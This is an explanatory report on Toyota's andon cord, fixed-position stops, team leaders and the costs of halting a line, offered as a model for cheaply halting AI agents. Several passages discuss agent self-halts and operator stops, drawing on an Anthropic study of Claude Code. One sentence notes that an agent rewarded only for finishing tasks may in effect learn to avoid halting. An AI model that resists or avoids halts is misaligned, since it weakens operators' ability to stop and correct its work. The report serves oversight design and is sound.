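# Andon cords and stop-the-line authority as a model for halting AI agents at low cost

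## What an andon cord is and what a halt costs

An andon is a signal that shows where a problem is on a production line and calls someone to it. The word is Japanese for "lamp". In a factory, the andon is usually an overhead board with a number for each workstation. A number lights up when a worker pulls a cord or presses a button, or when a sensor on a machine detects a fault. The carmaker Toyota gave every worker on its assembly lines this signal and the authority to stop the line if nobody solves the problem in time. People who design AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, similarly need a way to stop work that has gone wrong, and it must take little enough time and effort that someone will use it.

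### The moving line

On a moving assembly line, a conveyor carries each vehicle past a row of workers, who each do one small job on it. Ford opened the most influential such line in 1913. The Henry Ford's *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021) describes it as combining interchangeable parts, finely divided labour and the movement of the work to the worker. The time a worker has to do the job on one vehicle is the cycle time, about a minute on a car assembly line. The pace of output determines the cycle time. The Henry Ford's *Machine for Forming Steering Wheels, Ford Rouge Plant, 1934* gives a rate of one car every 49 seconds for Ford's Rouge factory. On a line running at that rate, a worker who takes longer than 49 seconds over a job falls behind.

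A car with a loose bolt moves on when its minute at a station ends, even if nobody has tightened the bolt, and workers further along fit other parts on top of it. Stopping the conveyor would give someone time to tighten the bolt, but everyone else on the line would have to wait.

### From the loom to the andon

Toyota's practice of stopping work when a fault occurs predates its cars. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the inventor who founded the Toyota Group, developed a power loom that stopped when the crosswise thread broke or ran out. A loom that kept running after a break wove damaged cloth until somebody noticed. By 1905 his company was selling a loom that also stopped when a lengthwise thread broke. According to Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*, the instruction manual for that loom already listed an advantage besides better cloth: nobody had to watch the machine constantly, so one operator could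 run several.

Jidoka is the principle that a machine or line stops when something abnormal happens, so that defects go no further. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who did most to build Toyota's production system, brought it from weaving to car making. He had worked at a Toyoda textile company, where he saw one worker tend up to 20 automatic looms, but in the car company's machine shops he found one worker at each machine. Full automation cost too much for the small number of cars Toyota then made. According to Toyota's *Facility Modernization Five-year Plan*, its engineers instead fitted ordinary machine tools with simple feed mechanisms and micro-switches that shut the machine off. One worker could then look after several machines.

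When a machine stops by itself, somebody has to find out that it has stopped. In *Summary Notes from Art Smalley Interview with Mr. Harada*, Tomo Harada, who spent 35 years in Toyota's engineering and manufacturing, recalled how the company solved this in areas with many machines and few people. Toyota first put a light on each machine and later hung large boards overhead that showed which process was down.

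A different Harada, Takehiko, gives the most specific account of where the andon began. In his book on Ohno, quoted in Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?*, he places the first one on the engine machining line at Toyota's Honsha plant and describes a button rather than a cord. A worker who expected to miss the allotted time pressed it, and a yellow light came on. If the team had not caught up by a set point, the light turned red and the line stopped. Toyota soon extended the system to automated lines, where a yellow light came on if a part failed to move through a section as expected. Takehiko Harada gives no year. Toyota UK dates the company's use of andon to 1950, while a timeline cited by Lean Blog puts the first lights in 1957, so the evidence dates the andon only to the 1950s.

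Ford had a stop cord before Toyota did. A 1931 book describes workers at Ford's Rouge factory who could stop the conveyor by pulling an overhead cord, which also lit a numbered lamp in a control room. If the stoppage lasted more than two minutes, the control room sent a mechanic. Toyota's managers studied the Rouge closely in 1950 and may have taken the idea from it, but Lean Blog found no document that proves this.

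### A pull is a call for help

A Toyota worker who pulls the andon cord is calling for help. The line keeps running to the end of the current job and stops there only if the problem remains. Most pulls never stop the line, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), and a stop usually affects one segment of the line while the rest of the plant keeps running. The common belief that every pull stops the line fits Ford's 1931 cord better than Toyota's.

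Toyota's own publicity has helped to spread the mistake. Toyota UK's guide *Andon* describes an alert that "automatically halts production". A reader pointed out that Toyota's plant in Kentucky had described the andon as an alert system, with a stop only when the team leader (the person kept free to answer pulls on a Toyota line) could not solve the problem in time. Toyota UK replied that both descriptions were essentially correct, but its explanation agrees with Kentucky's. Ohno also distinguished a call for help from a stop. In his definition, given in O'Reilly's *Glossary of Major Terms*, a green light means normal work, yellow means a worker wants help, and red means the line has to stop.

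At Toyota, a worker can pull the andon cord on only a suspicion, because the signal doesn't commit anyone to stopping the line. A designer who copies the popular version of the cord will instead build an emergency switch that stops work immediately with one action and requires a restart every time.

### Machines that stop themselves and people who stop them

Toyota's definition of jidoka includes two kinds of stop, which catch different faults. Either the equipment detects an abnormality and stops automatically, or the operator pulls the stop cord.

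An automatic stop depends on someone first defining "abnormal" and working out how to measure it. Tomo Harada gave Smalley several examples. A grinding machine measures a crankshaft as it grinds and stops if the part is the wrong size. On an engine line with six types of alternator, a lamp shows the worker which bin to take from, and a light curtain in front of the bins stops the line if the worker does not take the right part. Harada said it is much harder to build a machine to detect other conditions, such as the sharpness of a cutting tool. Toyota therefore has people do a job by hand and learn what goes wrong before they automate it.

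A person can stop the line for reasons that no one listed in advance, including ones unrelated to the product that a sensor on the car would not detect. *The Birth of Lean* (Shimokawa and Fujimoto, 2009), a collection of conversations with the people who shaped Toyota's management, includes the advice that workers should stop the line when the job exhausts them, so that others see the problem and can look for a better posture or job rotation.

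In this report, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, accounts and other software. The operator is the person or team that runs the agent, supervises it and can stop it. A halt is a temporary interruption from which the work can resume. It is a self-halt when the agent begins it, usually to ask a person for a decision, and an operator stop when a person imposes it. Either kind needs a responder, the person who answers the halt and decides what happens next. With a single agent, the operator is often also the responder, but a company that runs hundreds may have to appoint someone to the role.

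An AI agent takes the place of both the machine and the worker, so the comparison with the factory is inexact. The agent can stop on a fixed rule, as the loom did when a thread broke, or because something in the task looks wrong or unclear, which is closer to a worker pulling the cord.

There is some evidence of how often each kind of halt occurs in ordinary use. The AI company Anthropic examined about 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. In a separate sample of stops and interruptions the two sides had different reasons:

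| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
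| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

The lists hardly overlap, because the agent mostly stopped over things it could tell were missing, while users mostly stepped in over things it had not noticed or could not know. Relying on either kind of halt alone would therefore be risky. The figures call for some caution because Claude itself sorted the reasons into groups, nearly all the work was programming, and Anthropic concedes that the agent may not have been stopping at the right moments. Some interruptions were not halts in the sense used here, since a user who has had enough help does not mean to resume the work.

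### What a halt costs

The cost of a halt consists of the lost work, the responder's time, the restart, and any negative consequences for whoever called it.

Lost work is the easiest loss to count. Suppose a line with 100 workers and a cycle time of one minute stops for two minutes because of one bolt. The plant builds two fewer cars and pays for 200 minutes of idle labour. Stopping at a bad moment adds to the loss. If the conveyor could halt at any point, it would interrupt every other worker in the middle of a job, and they might then assemble parts incorrectly, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon*. Shimokawa and Fujimoto give painting as an example of work that cannot stop at all without damage. An agent has the same difficulty when partway through moving files or making a payment. It needs a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without causing harm or leaving an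 action half done.

The responder's time costs money even when nobody calls. A team leader who is busy with production work cannot come at once, so Takehiko Harada warned against giving team leaders routine jobs just because no light was flashing. Someone who answers an agent's question also needs time to understand what the agent has done and then decide.

Restarting work after a halt takes time. Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, in a handbook on Toyota's methods that Lean Blog summarises, compare a restarting line to cars at a traffic light that has turned green. The cars move off one after another, so the whole queue takes a while to get moving. An agent that resumes after an hour must first check whether a file has changed or its access to an account has expired.

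The fourth part falls on a person and does not appear in production figures. When a worker pulls the cord, a lamp lights up with the worker's station number and a supervisor walks over. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) observes that a worker who lets the defect pass avoids this and goes home at the same hour. An operator who stops an agent may likewise have to explain a missed deadline. It is less obvious whether the agent loses anything by halting, but a system rewarded in training only for finishing tasks has in effect learned that halting is a loss.

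These four have to be weighed against the consequences of carrying on with a fault. Somebody has to sort out the defective parts later and repair them, and meanwhile the process may produce more. The cause also becomes harder to find. Tomo Harada told Smalley that it is often too late to trace a defect from a quality report even one day old, because "the evidence is all gone". Toyota UK also argues that stopping, though it appears to waste time and output, saves time in the long run because people can remove the cause.

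A little arithmetic shows how the two sides relate. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected fault is real, *F* the cost of carrying on if it is, and *H* the cost of a halt. If the halt would prevent the damage, it is worth calling when

*p* × *F* > *H*.

If a fault would take 60 minutes of labour to fix later, a 30-minute halt is worthwhile only when the worker thinks the chance of a fault is above 50 per cent. For a 3-minute halt, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. At that threshold, about nineteen calls in twenty find no fault, but the plant still loses no time overall. Short halts therefore bring many false alarms, and a manager who tries to eliminate them will miss real faults as well.

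The sum assumes that whoever decides to halt also bears the consequences, which is seldom true on an assembly line. The plant pays for the idle labour and the later repairs. The worker faces embarrassment or blame as soon as the line stops, and may never hear again of a defect they let through. The only person in a position to call a halt may therefore be deterred from doing so even when it would cost the company little.

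Toyota raised one cost of a halt, the cost of responding, by paying for team leaders who have to be free when a call comes. In return, its stops are shorter and rarer. Which costs of a halt did Toyota reduce, how did it reduce them, and can the people who build and run AI agents do the same?

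## How a Toyota line handles a pull, step by step

Toyota reduced the work lost to halts mainly by delaying the stop briefly after a worker calls for help. The line keeps running while someone comes to help, so most problems cause no lost production. For example, a worker on a line with a one-minute cycle time might find that a bolt will not tighten.

### From the pull to the restart

The worker first has to recognise a problem. Each job has a standard sequence and a set time, so the worker can spot a departure from the standard, such as a bolt that won't tighten, a missing part or a job running late. John Shook joined Toyota in 1983 to help prepare NUMMI, its joint plant with General Motors in California. In *How to Change a Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he explains that a worker under Toyota's system knows what counts as a problem, what to do about it, and exactly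 what will happen after calling for help.

The worker then pulls the cord. According to Toyota's April 1992 booklet on its production system, quoted by Lean Blog, the andon lights up and a supervisor hurries to the station. Meanwhile, the line keeps running to the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, and stops there. This rule is called the fixed-position stop.

Suppose the worker pulls the cord 35 seconds into the job. The car will reach the fixed position 25 seconds later. The team leader arrives after ten seconds, which leaves 15 to deal with the bolt. If a new bolt goes in properly, the leader pulls the cord a second time, the yellow light changes back to green, and the line never stops. If the thread in the car body is damaged, 15 seconds will not be enough, so the light turns red and the line stops when the car reaches the fixed position.

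According to Lean Blog, Liker and Meier's handbook puts the time between a pull and a stop at roughly 5 to 30 seconds. On a one-minute line, that would mean workers usually pull in the second half of the job. A worker who pulls as soon as a bolt sticks gives the leader more time to respond.

If a problem stops the line, the leader and the worker deal with it, and then an alarm warns everyone that the conveyor is about to move. The other workers had finished their jobs when the line stopped, so they can all start their next jobs together.

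The leader still has to find out why the bolt would not tighten. *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (Lean Blog, 2012), Mark Graban's account of a visit to a Corolla factory in Japan, uses a dropped bolt to distinguish fixing the immediate problem from addressing its cause. Somebody picks up the bolt, and later somebody improves the tool so that workers drop fewer of them. According to Lean Blog, Takehiko Harada expected team leaders to study the causes of earlier calls whenever the andon was quiet. They can decide where to start by counting pulls by cause.

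### Who decides that the line stops

According to the 1992 booklet, the line stops at the fixed position after a worker pulls the cord. The booklet doesn't mention anyone deciding whether to let it stop. In Shook's account, the line halts there "only after the team leader has made the decision to let it stop". If the team leader is busy elsewhere and never comes, the line still stops under the booklet's rule, but on a literal reading of Shook it keeps moving with the fault still in the car.

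Liker and Meier's second pull largely reconciles the two accounts, because the first pull sets up a stop and the second cancels it. A leader who stands at the station and does not pull has, in Shook's words, decided to let the line stop, and if no leader is there, the line stops anyway. Graban also understands a stop to be the default at Toyota (*Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons*, Lean Blog). The booklet is therefore the better guide to how Toyota's assembly lines behave when nobody intervenes, and Shook is the better guide to what a leader does on reaching the station. NUMMI may have been an exception, since Shook does not describe its controls and the plant's website said only that the cord "can stop the line".

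Unlike Toyota, Ford seems to have required a second action to stop the line. A former Ford employee, commenting on Graban's article, recalled a white button that called the team leader and a separate red one for stopping the line if the leader could not solve the problem. If nobody pressed the red button, the fault moved on to the next station. Graban suspected that this arrangement would discourage stops. The Ford account is one person's recollection, but anyone who copies the andon has to choose whether an unanswered call stops the line, as at Toyota, or lets it keep running.

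A leader can also cancel the stop without solving the problem. *Implementing Lean Manufacturing Through Factory Design* (Flinchbaugh, 1998), an MIT thesis written for Chrysler, describes a Toyota team leader's choice between repairing the car at the station and tagging it for repair after it leaves the line. Graban's guide at the Takaoka factory explained that the choice depends on whether workers can still reach the part later. They can correct a steering wheel at the end of the line, but they can't reach a wiring harness once other parts cover it. Leaders therefore make exceptions to Toyota's aim of never passing a defect to the next station, although the Lean Enterprise Institute claims that the fixed-position stop always achieves it.

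Some faults require the line to stop before the current job is finished. Another commenter on Graban's article, who appeared to work at Toyota, described a second kind of pull box that stops the line immediately, for instance when equipment is about to travel too far. Nobody has confirmed this detail, but a plant would need something like it, because 25 seconds is too long to wait if a machine is about to hit someone.

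### What the delay saves

To see how much production the delay can save, suppose a stretch of line has 40 workstations, a one-minute cycle time and 200 pulls in a 450-minute shift. Suppose also that a team leader needs 30 seconds to reach a station and solve a typical problem, that no two stops overlap, and that restarting takes no time.

If each of the 200 pulls stopped the line immediately for 30 seconds, the line would lose 100 minutes, or 22% of the shift. With a fixed-position stop, the line stops only if a problem is still unsolved when the job ends. If leaders solve 95% of the problems in time and the other ten stop the line for a minute each, it loses 10 minutes, or 2.2% of the shift.

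The 95% figure is an assumption, and the documented figure is lower. Flinchbaugh reports that about one pull in six stops the line at Toyota. He took the number from a Harvard Business School case study of the company's American subsidiary and checked it with former Toyota managers. At that rate, about 33 of the 200 pulls would stop the line.

| Rule | Stops | Length of each | Time lost | Share of shift |
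|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pull stops the line at once | 200 | 30 seconds | 100 minutes | 22% |
| Fixed-position stop, 5% unsolved | 10 | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 2.2% |
| Fixed-position stop, one in six unsolved | 33 | 1 minute | 33 minutes | 7.3% |

Even at the less favourable rate, the delay saves two-thirds of the lost time. The assumption about restarts also makes the immediate stop look better than it is. If each restart took ten seconds, 200 restarts would add another 33 minutes, while ten restarts would add less than two minutes.

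The number of pulls is realistic for a line of this length. Flinchbaugh estimates from Toyota's data that a workstation completes about 550 jobs between line stops. If one pull in six leads to a stop, a worker pulls about once every 92 jobs, or five times in a shift of 450 jobs. Forty workers would pull almost 200 times per shift.

Stopping at the end of a job also keeps the stations in step, which the booklet gives as a reason for the rule, and it prevents the mistakes that interrupting a job halfway can cause.

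### The team leader

The delay is useful only if someone can arrive before it ends. Suppose the worker pulled the cord 30 seconds before the fixed position, and the team leader in the example was at another station and took two and a half minutes to arrive and solve the problem. Each pull would then stop the line for two minutes. Two hundred pulls would stop it for 400 of the shift's 450 minutes, so the plant could not let workers use the cord as often as Toyota's do.

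Shook describes the response as management's promise that the team leader will come within the job cycle. At NUMMI that promise covered a couple of thousand workers, and the cycle was about a minute. Keeping the promise takes a lot of people. Graban counted an average of one team leader for every eight workers at Takaoka, and saw leaders reach a station within seconds of a pull. Flinchbaugh's thesis also gives about eight workers per leader, and his later teaching case, *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, gives six to ten. With eight workers per leader, one person in nine, or 11%, has no fixed place on the line, though Graban put the share at 14% of the labour.

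In Flinchbaugh's description of Toyota's hierarchy, team leaders hold union jobs, like the workers, and are not part of management. Above them, a group leader runs a section of the line with three or four teams. A team leader who cannot solve a problem has to decide quickly whether to escalate it, according to Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024).

Someone at Toyota asked Ohno how to write standard instructions for people who cannot know where the next problem will be. Harada recorded Ohno's answer: "Once the andon flashes, start moving; go fix the problem."

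Even a leader with no routine production work cannot follow that instruction if calls come too often. At one pull per worker every 92 jobs, a leader with eight workers gets a call about every eleven and a half minutes. If each call takes a minute and calls come at random, there is about an 8% chance that a second will arrive during the first. On a badly run line with five times as many problems, the chance rises to 35%, and workers would often wait past the fixed position because the leader was busy with someone else. Liker and Meier therefore advise companies to stabilize their processes and appoint enough leaders before they let workers stop the line.

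### Buffers between segments

When a line does stop, the rest of the plant can usually keep going for a while. The lines that Liker and Meier describe consist of straight segments joined by U-shaped turns, where a few cars wait as a buffer. If one segment stops, the next segment takes cars from the buffer between them, and the previous segment keeps sending cars into the empty places in the buffer ahead of it. Each buffer therefore needs both cars and empty places. The next segment runs out of work once its buffer is empty, and the previous segment has to stop once the buffer ahead of it is full.

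Flinchbaugh built a mathematical model to work out how long the segments and how large the buffers should be. The model treats every workstation as having the same small chance *p* of stopping the line during a job. A segment with *n* stations keeps running only if none of them stops it, so the chance of a stop in any one cycle is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one job in 550 causes a stop, a segment of 33 stations has a 5.8% chance of stopping in each cycle, or about one stop every 17 cars. Flinchbaugh's basic design had six such segments. Joined into a single conveyor with 198 stations, they would have a 30% chance of stopping in each cycle, and each stop would idle the whole plant. He calculated that an assembly plant without any buffers would produce 60% less than one with a buffer after every station.

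A buffer after every station would need far too much floor space and conveyor. It would also hide problems, because a car waiting between stations would take longer to reach the person who would notice a fault. Flinchbaugh settled on segments of 20 to 40 stations, with room for 10 to 20 cars between segments. More buffer space than that made little difference. In his sample calculation, with 33 stations in each segment and room for 15 cars, the second segment ran out of cars about 8% of the time.

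Liker and Meier describe smaller buffers than Flinchbaugh's, holding no more than about ten minutes' worth of cars in total. Flinchbaugh was designing for Chrysler, which had never used an andon, so larger buffers made sense. Neither size would protect a plant from a long breakdown. The buffers in Flinchbaugh's model cover only stops of a few cycles at most, and they depend on a gap between shifts, when a segment that has fallen behind can work overtime to refill them.

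Toyota also allows for stops when it sets the speed of the line, using a method Flinchbaugh learned from a former Toyota manager. If customers want 480 cars from an eight-hour shift, the plant needs to build one every 60 seconds. Toyota expects to lose about 5% of the time, or 24 cars, so it sets the pace at 57 seconds per car. A team that stops the line for a normal number of problems can still meet the day's target, so managers have less reason to discourage pulls.

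### When stopping pays, and when it does not

Kim (2004), in *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line*, found very little analytical work on how output and quality affect each other in a factory. Li and Blumenfeld (2005), two researchers at General Motors, addressed the andon most directly in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines*. They derived formulas for the number of good products a line makes per hour and found that stopping the line to solve problems yields more good products when repairs are short.

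A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why the length of the repair matters. Let *T* be the cycle time, *q* the share of cars with a fault, and *t* the average time for which the line stops per fault. Assume that a car leaving the line with a fault is worthless. A line that never stops makes (1 − *q*)/*T* good cars a minute. A line that stops for every fault makes only good cars, but more slowly, at 1/(*T* + *qt*) a minute. The second line makes more good cars when

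*t* < *T*/(1 − *q*).

If few cars have faults, the right-hand side is close to *T*. Stopping therefore produces more good cars as long as the average stop is shorter than about one cycle, because a faulty car wastes one cycle of the line's time. For example, a line with a one-minute cycle and faults in 2% of cars makes 980 good cars in 1,000 minutes if it never stops, 990 if it stops for 30 seconds per fault, and 943 if it stops for three minutes per fault.

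The fixed-position stop makes this condition much easier to meet. If leaders solve five out of six faults before the job ends, those five add nothing to the average. The sixth can then stop the line for about six minutes before the plant makes fewer good cars than it would by never stopping.

The calculation overstates the case for stopping when a plant can easily repair the car afterwards. A crooked steering wheel takes a few minutes to fix at the end of the line, so even a one-minute stop that idles 40 workers wastes more working time than it saves. The calculation understates the case when a fault will be hard to reach later or will recur on the next car. It also treats *q* as fixed, although a plant that looks for the causes of its pulls should find fewer faults over time.

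In Flinchbaugh's model, output dropped by 4.5% when each station went 300 jobs between stops instead of 550. He chose 300 only as an illustration because Chrysler had no data of its own. He concluded that solving the causes of stops was the best way to raise output because it needed no extra conveyor or floor space. The model counts cars without regard to their quality, so it does not measure what the plant gains by catching faults.

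After a plant introduces the andon, the line stops for problems that workers used to leave for the repair area. Flinchbaugh therefore expected stoppages to increase at first and to fall below their old level only after people had removed enough of the causes. He based this on a diagram of how the factors influence one another, without measurements from a plant. Managers under pressure to keep the line running may stop using the andon before the fixes have had time to take effect, because that is the fastest way to recover the lost minutes.

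## Why workers pull the cord in some plants and not in others

Workers who expect trouble for pulling the andon cord will stop pulling it, so managers who want to win back lost minutes do not have to forbid it. A worker who pulls the cord can be identified and faces the consequences immediately, while the consequences of a missed defect come later and fall on nobody in particular. Mark Graban, writing on Lean Blog, therefore expects most workers in most companies to keep quiet, and he regards this as a rational decision to protect themselves.

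### The worker's own calculation

The plant's threshold for a 3-minute halt was a 5 per cent chance of a fault, but the worker has different things to weigh. Let *p* again be the chance that the fault is real, and let *t* be the chance that somebody traces a missed fault back to the worker, who then suffers an amount of blame *b*. A false alarm costs the worker an amount of embarrassment *e*. Assume that a pull for a real fault costs the worker nothing. The worker then gains by pulling when

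*p* × *t* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *e*.

Suppose the blame for a missed fault is ten times as unpleasant as the embarrassment of a false alarm, but managers trace only one missed fault in ten. The worker will pull the cord only if the chance of a fault is above 50 per cent, ten times the plant's threshold. If managers traced every missed fault, the worker's threshold would fall to about 9 per cent, which is still too high for the plant, and everyone would have a new reason to hide mistakes. If false alarms caused no embarrassment, the worker would lose nothing by pulling the cord on any suspicion.

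The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the reaction to a false alarm matters. At the plant's threshold, only one pull in twenty finds a real fault, so a leader who thanks workers only for real faults will rarely thank them. Graban thinks the real test comes when the same worker has been wrong twice in a row, and that the supervisor's behaviour in the first ten seconds decides the worker's reputation.

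### What makes a pull cheap for the worker

A worker who has to judge alone whether something counts as a problem takes a personal risk with every pull of the cord. An agreed standard reduces that risk. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) draws on interviews with managers, workers and union officials at NUMMI, the joint General Motors and Toyota plant in Fremont, California. One union official described how most American car plants set standards. An engineer worked out the job in an office, the foreman redesigned it to his own liking, and the worker pretended to follow the foreman's version whenever the foreman walked past. Nobody could then say what counted as a departure from the standard. At NUMMI, team members timed one another with a stopwatch, agreed on one way of doing the job and compared it with the other shift's. A worker who could not complete that sequence could pull the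 cord for a reason the team had already accepted.

Toyota also made pulling the cord a duty. In MIT Sloan Management Review, John Shook recalls that managers from General Motors (GM) questioned giving Fremont's workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it intended to give them "the obligation to stop it" whenever they found a problem. The obligation matters to a worker who dislikes attention, because it makes pulling the cord part of the job rather than a choice to interrupt other people that the worker may have to defend. The worker would instead have to explain a failure to pull.

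Graban (2024), in *Psychological Safety*, doubts that ordering people to speak up achieves much. Psychological safety is a person's belief that they can speak candidly at work without punishment. Graban argues that pulling the cord remains an individual choice regardless of the rules, and that people base it on how their leaders have treated them. He is a consultant giving his professional opinion, without measurements.

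An incident at Mazda's plant in Michigan supports him. *Management's "Ideal" Concept* (Parker and Slaughter, 1989) quotes a worker whose colleague pulled the cord several times on a bad day. The next day, several managers came to watch her and set up a video camera. She fell further behind, followed her work too far past her station, fell off the end of a platform and injured her ankle. The managers told her it was her own fault for not pulling the cord. The story comes from one unnamed colleague, but it shows how an obligation to pull the cord can make matters worse when pulling it also brings scrutiny, because managers can then blame the worker whether or not she pulls it.

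The worker also needs a practical way to get help. In early 1995, at an assembly plant near Detroit, Shook watched a worker attach the wrong part to a car. An automated process had broken down, and the worker was doing the job without it. He noticed his mistake quickly, but the car had already left his station. He had no cord and no team leader nearby. The only control was a red button about 30 paces away. Pressing it would have immediately shut down the entire line and brought a supervisor, whose response he probably would not have liked. He did nothing, and Shook believes that nobody else ever found out.

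At two paces a second, walking to that button and back would take half a minute, while the next car waited for its parts. Even with a closer button, the worker could not have called for help without stopping everyone. Shook saw this at one plant on one day, so the case explains why a worker there didn't call for help but doesn't show how common such arrangements were.

Even with a leader close by, a worker soon learns from the leader's reaction whether to call again. In *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* (Wilms, Hardcastle and Zell, 1994), a former GM worker describes finding a bolt missing at the old Fremont plant and calling the supervisor over. The supervisor answered, "What's the matter with you boy, you goin' to buy it? Move it!"

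NUMMI's future team leaders and supervisors trained at Toyota's Takaoka plant before production began. When Shook and his colleagues asked what they most wanted to take home, they named the ability to solve problems without looking for someone to blame. They said Toyota's people asked "why" five times to find a cause, whereas at home they were used to the "five whos". According to Shook, the trainers still called out anyone who kept repeating the same mistake, "loud and clear". Workers therefore still take some risk when pulling the cord reveals their own mistake, at least if they have made it before.

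Workers need to see problems fixed as well as get a polite response. Graban distinguishes fear from futility, because people who feel safe may still keep quiet if they expect nobody to act. Carlos Romero, an assembly worker at NUMMI, told Adler that oil had dripped onto his head for over a year although he regularly complained to his American managers. He then showed the leak to a visitor from Japan. About half an hour later the visitor returned with workers who put up a canvas, and the next day others sealed the leak with a metal plate. This was one of the few things that impressed Romero, who was a critic of NUMMI's management.

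### NUMMI and its rival explanations

Shook's main evidence that these conditions change behaviour is NUMMI. GM closed its Fremont plant in 1982, after years in which absenteeism routinely ran over 20%. NUMMI began production in the same buildings in 1984. By Shook's account, absenteeism immediately fell to a steady 2%, and within a year quality went from the worst in GM to the best, "all with the exact same workers". Shook helped to develop the training programme, so he is judging his own work, but other observers confirm the fall in absenteeism. Adler gives a rate of about 25% before the closure and an average of 2.5% over NUMMI's first four years, and Wilms and colleagues report 98% attendance in 1985.

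NUMMI's workforce differed somewhat from the old plant's. GM laid off 5,700 people when it closed the plant. NUMMI hired 2,200 production workers over 20 months, about 85% of them from the old plant, so only about a third of those laid off came back. Those hired had chosen to apply and had passed three days of tests. Adler still doubts that NUMMI simply weeded out the troublemakers. The union had considerable influence over hiring, and the company took back the entire union leadership and several well-known militants.

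Absenteeism is an indirect measure of whether workers trust the cord, because NUMMI changed several other things that affect attendance. Three absences within 90 days brought a written warning, whatever the reason for them, and the company dismissed workers who repeatedly went over the limit, more than 80 of them by the time of Adler's interviews. It also kept no spare workers to fill in, so one person's absence made the day harder for the rest of the team. Many of the workers had also recently been unemployed, and about 40% of those GM had laid off at Fremont were still without work at the end of 1983.

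Comparing NUMMI with Fremont at its worst also makes the improvement look larger. Slaughter (1990), in *Management by Stress*, compares NUMMI's rate of about 2% with nearly 9% for GM as a whole. That difference is still large, but it is less than half the difference from Fremont.

George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, gave Adler a good reason to think workers were not driven only by fear of losing their jobs again. Plenty of other plants had closed and laid people off, he said, without any such improvement in quality and productivity, because their managers had not changed their approach. NUMMI's managers also gave workers a reason to feel more secure by promising not to lay anyone off unless severe economic conditions threatened the company. They kept this promise when poor sales in 1987 left them with 264 more workers than they needed, and moved those workers into training,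 improvement projects and preparations for a new model.

In Adler's interviews, Gary Convis, the head of manufacturing, estimated that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line stopped for about 30 minutes per shift, or 6% of an eight-hour shift. He treated a gradual fall in both numbers as a sign of better quality, but workers also pull the cord less often when they are afraid to.

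Bob Silva, a team leader who belonged to the union's opposition group, said that group leaders were rushing over to pull the cord again and keep the line going, and that some did not stay to find out what was wrong. He suspected that senior managers were pressuring them over lost time. Adler concluded from later interviews that the problem had been temporary. Convis's count of pulls could not have revealed it, because a manager who looked only at that number would have seen an improvement.

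### Georgetown and Dearborn

Schifferes (2007) reported for the BBC, in *The triumph of lean production*, that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

Schifferes gives no source for either number. He does not say how many workers each plant had or how many vehicles it built, so the figures can't be converted into pulls per worker or per vehicle. He also describes a pull as stopping the line, so it is unclear whether he counted calls for help or actual stops. Toyota's figure might include every call while Ford's includes only stops. That would exaggerate the difference but would not account for all of it. If one Toyota pull in six stops the line, 2,000 pulls a week would still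 mean more than 300 stops, compared with two at Ford.

The Toyota figure is surprisingly low compared with Flinchbaugh's estimates, which imply about five pulls per worker per shift. At that rate, 80 workers on a single shift would make 2,000 pulls in a five-day week, and Georgetown was a very large plant. Convis's 100 pulls a day at NUMMI also suggest a much lower rate. Either these counts leave out part of the plant, or Toyota's workers pull the cord less often than Flinchbaugh's estimates imply, so a designer should not treat any of these numbers as a target.

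Mistrust was only part of the problem at Dearborn. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* gives a fuller explanation from Jeffrey Liker, co-author of the handbook on Toyota's methods. Ford worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened, and it created team leaders who were free to answer pulls. Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, a plant that built the same series of trucks without team leaders. It told Dearborn to prove the role's value or lose it, and the plant lost it. Liker also blames older habits, including a system in which workers claimed jobs by seniority. He believes Dearborn's approach would have worked with enough time, but admits he cannot prove it.

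The finance department's test was hard for a new andon to pass. Team leaders' wages appear in the accounts immediately, but the benefit depends on workers learning to trust the response and on leaders removing the causes of faults. If Flinchbaugh was right that stoppages increase at first, an early comparison would make the plant with team leaders look worse. Liker gives no date for the decision, so the figure of two pulls a week may come from before or after Dearborn lost its team leaders.

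In 2026, for Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?*, Graban asked former Ford executives, quality managers and specialists in Toyota's methods whether Ford had improved since then. Most said that under Alan Mulally, who ran the company from 2006 to 2014, people had stopped hiding problems, but that much of the improvement had since disappeared. But almost all of them had left Ford between 2003 and 2008, so they knew most of this second-hand.

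Graban looked for more recent accounts in about sixty anonymous employee reviews of three Ford plants. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message*, he quotes a Michigan worker who wrote in June 2026 that the plant would "do whatever to keep that line running" and a Louisville worker who wrote that "the line doesn't stop". He found similar complaints about BMW's plant in South Carolina and a Mercedes-Benz plant in Alabama. Graban says the sample is too small and unsystematic to establish how any of these plants operates.

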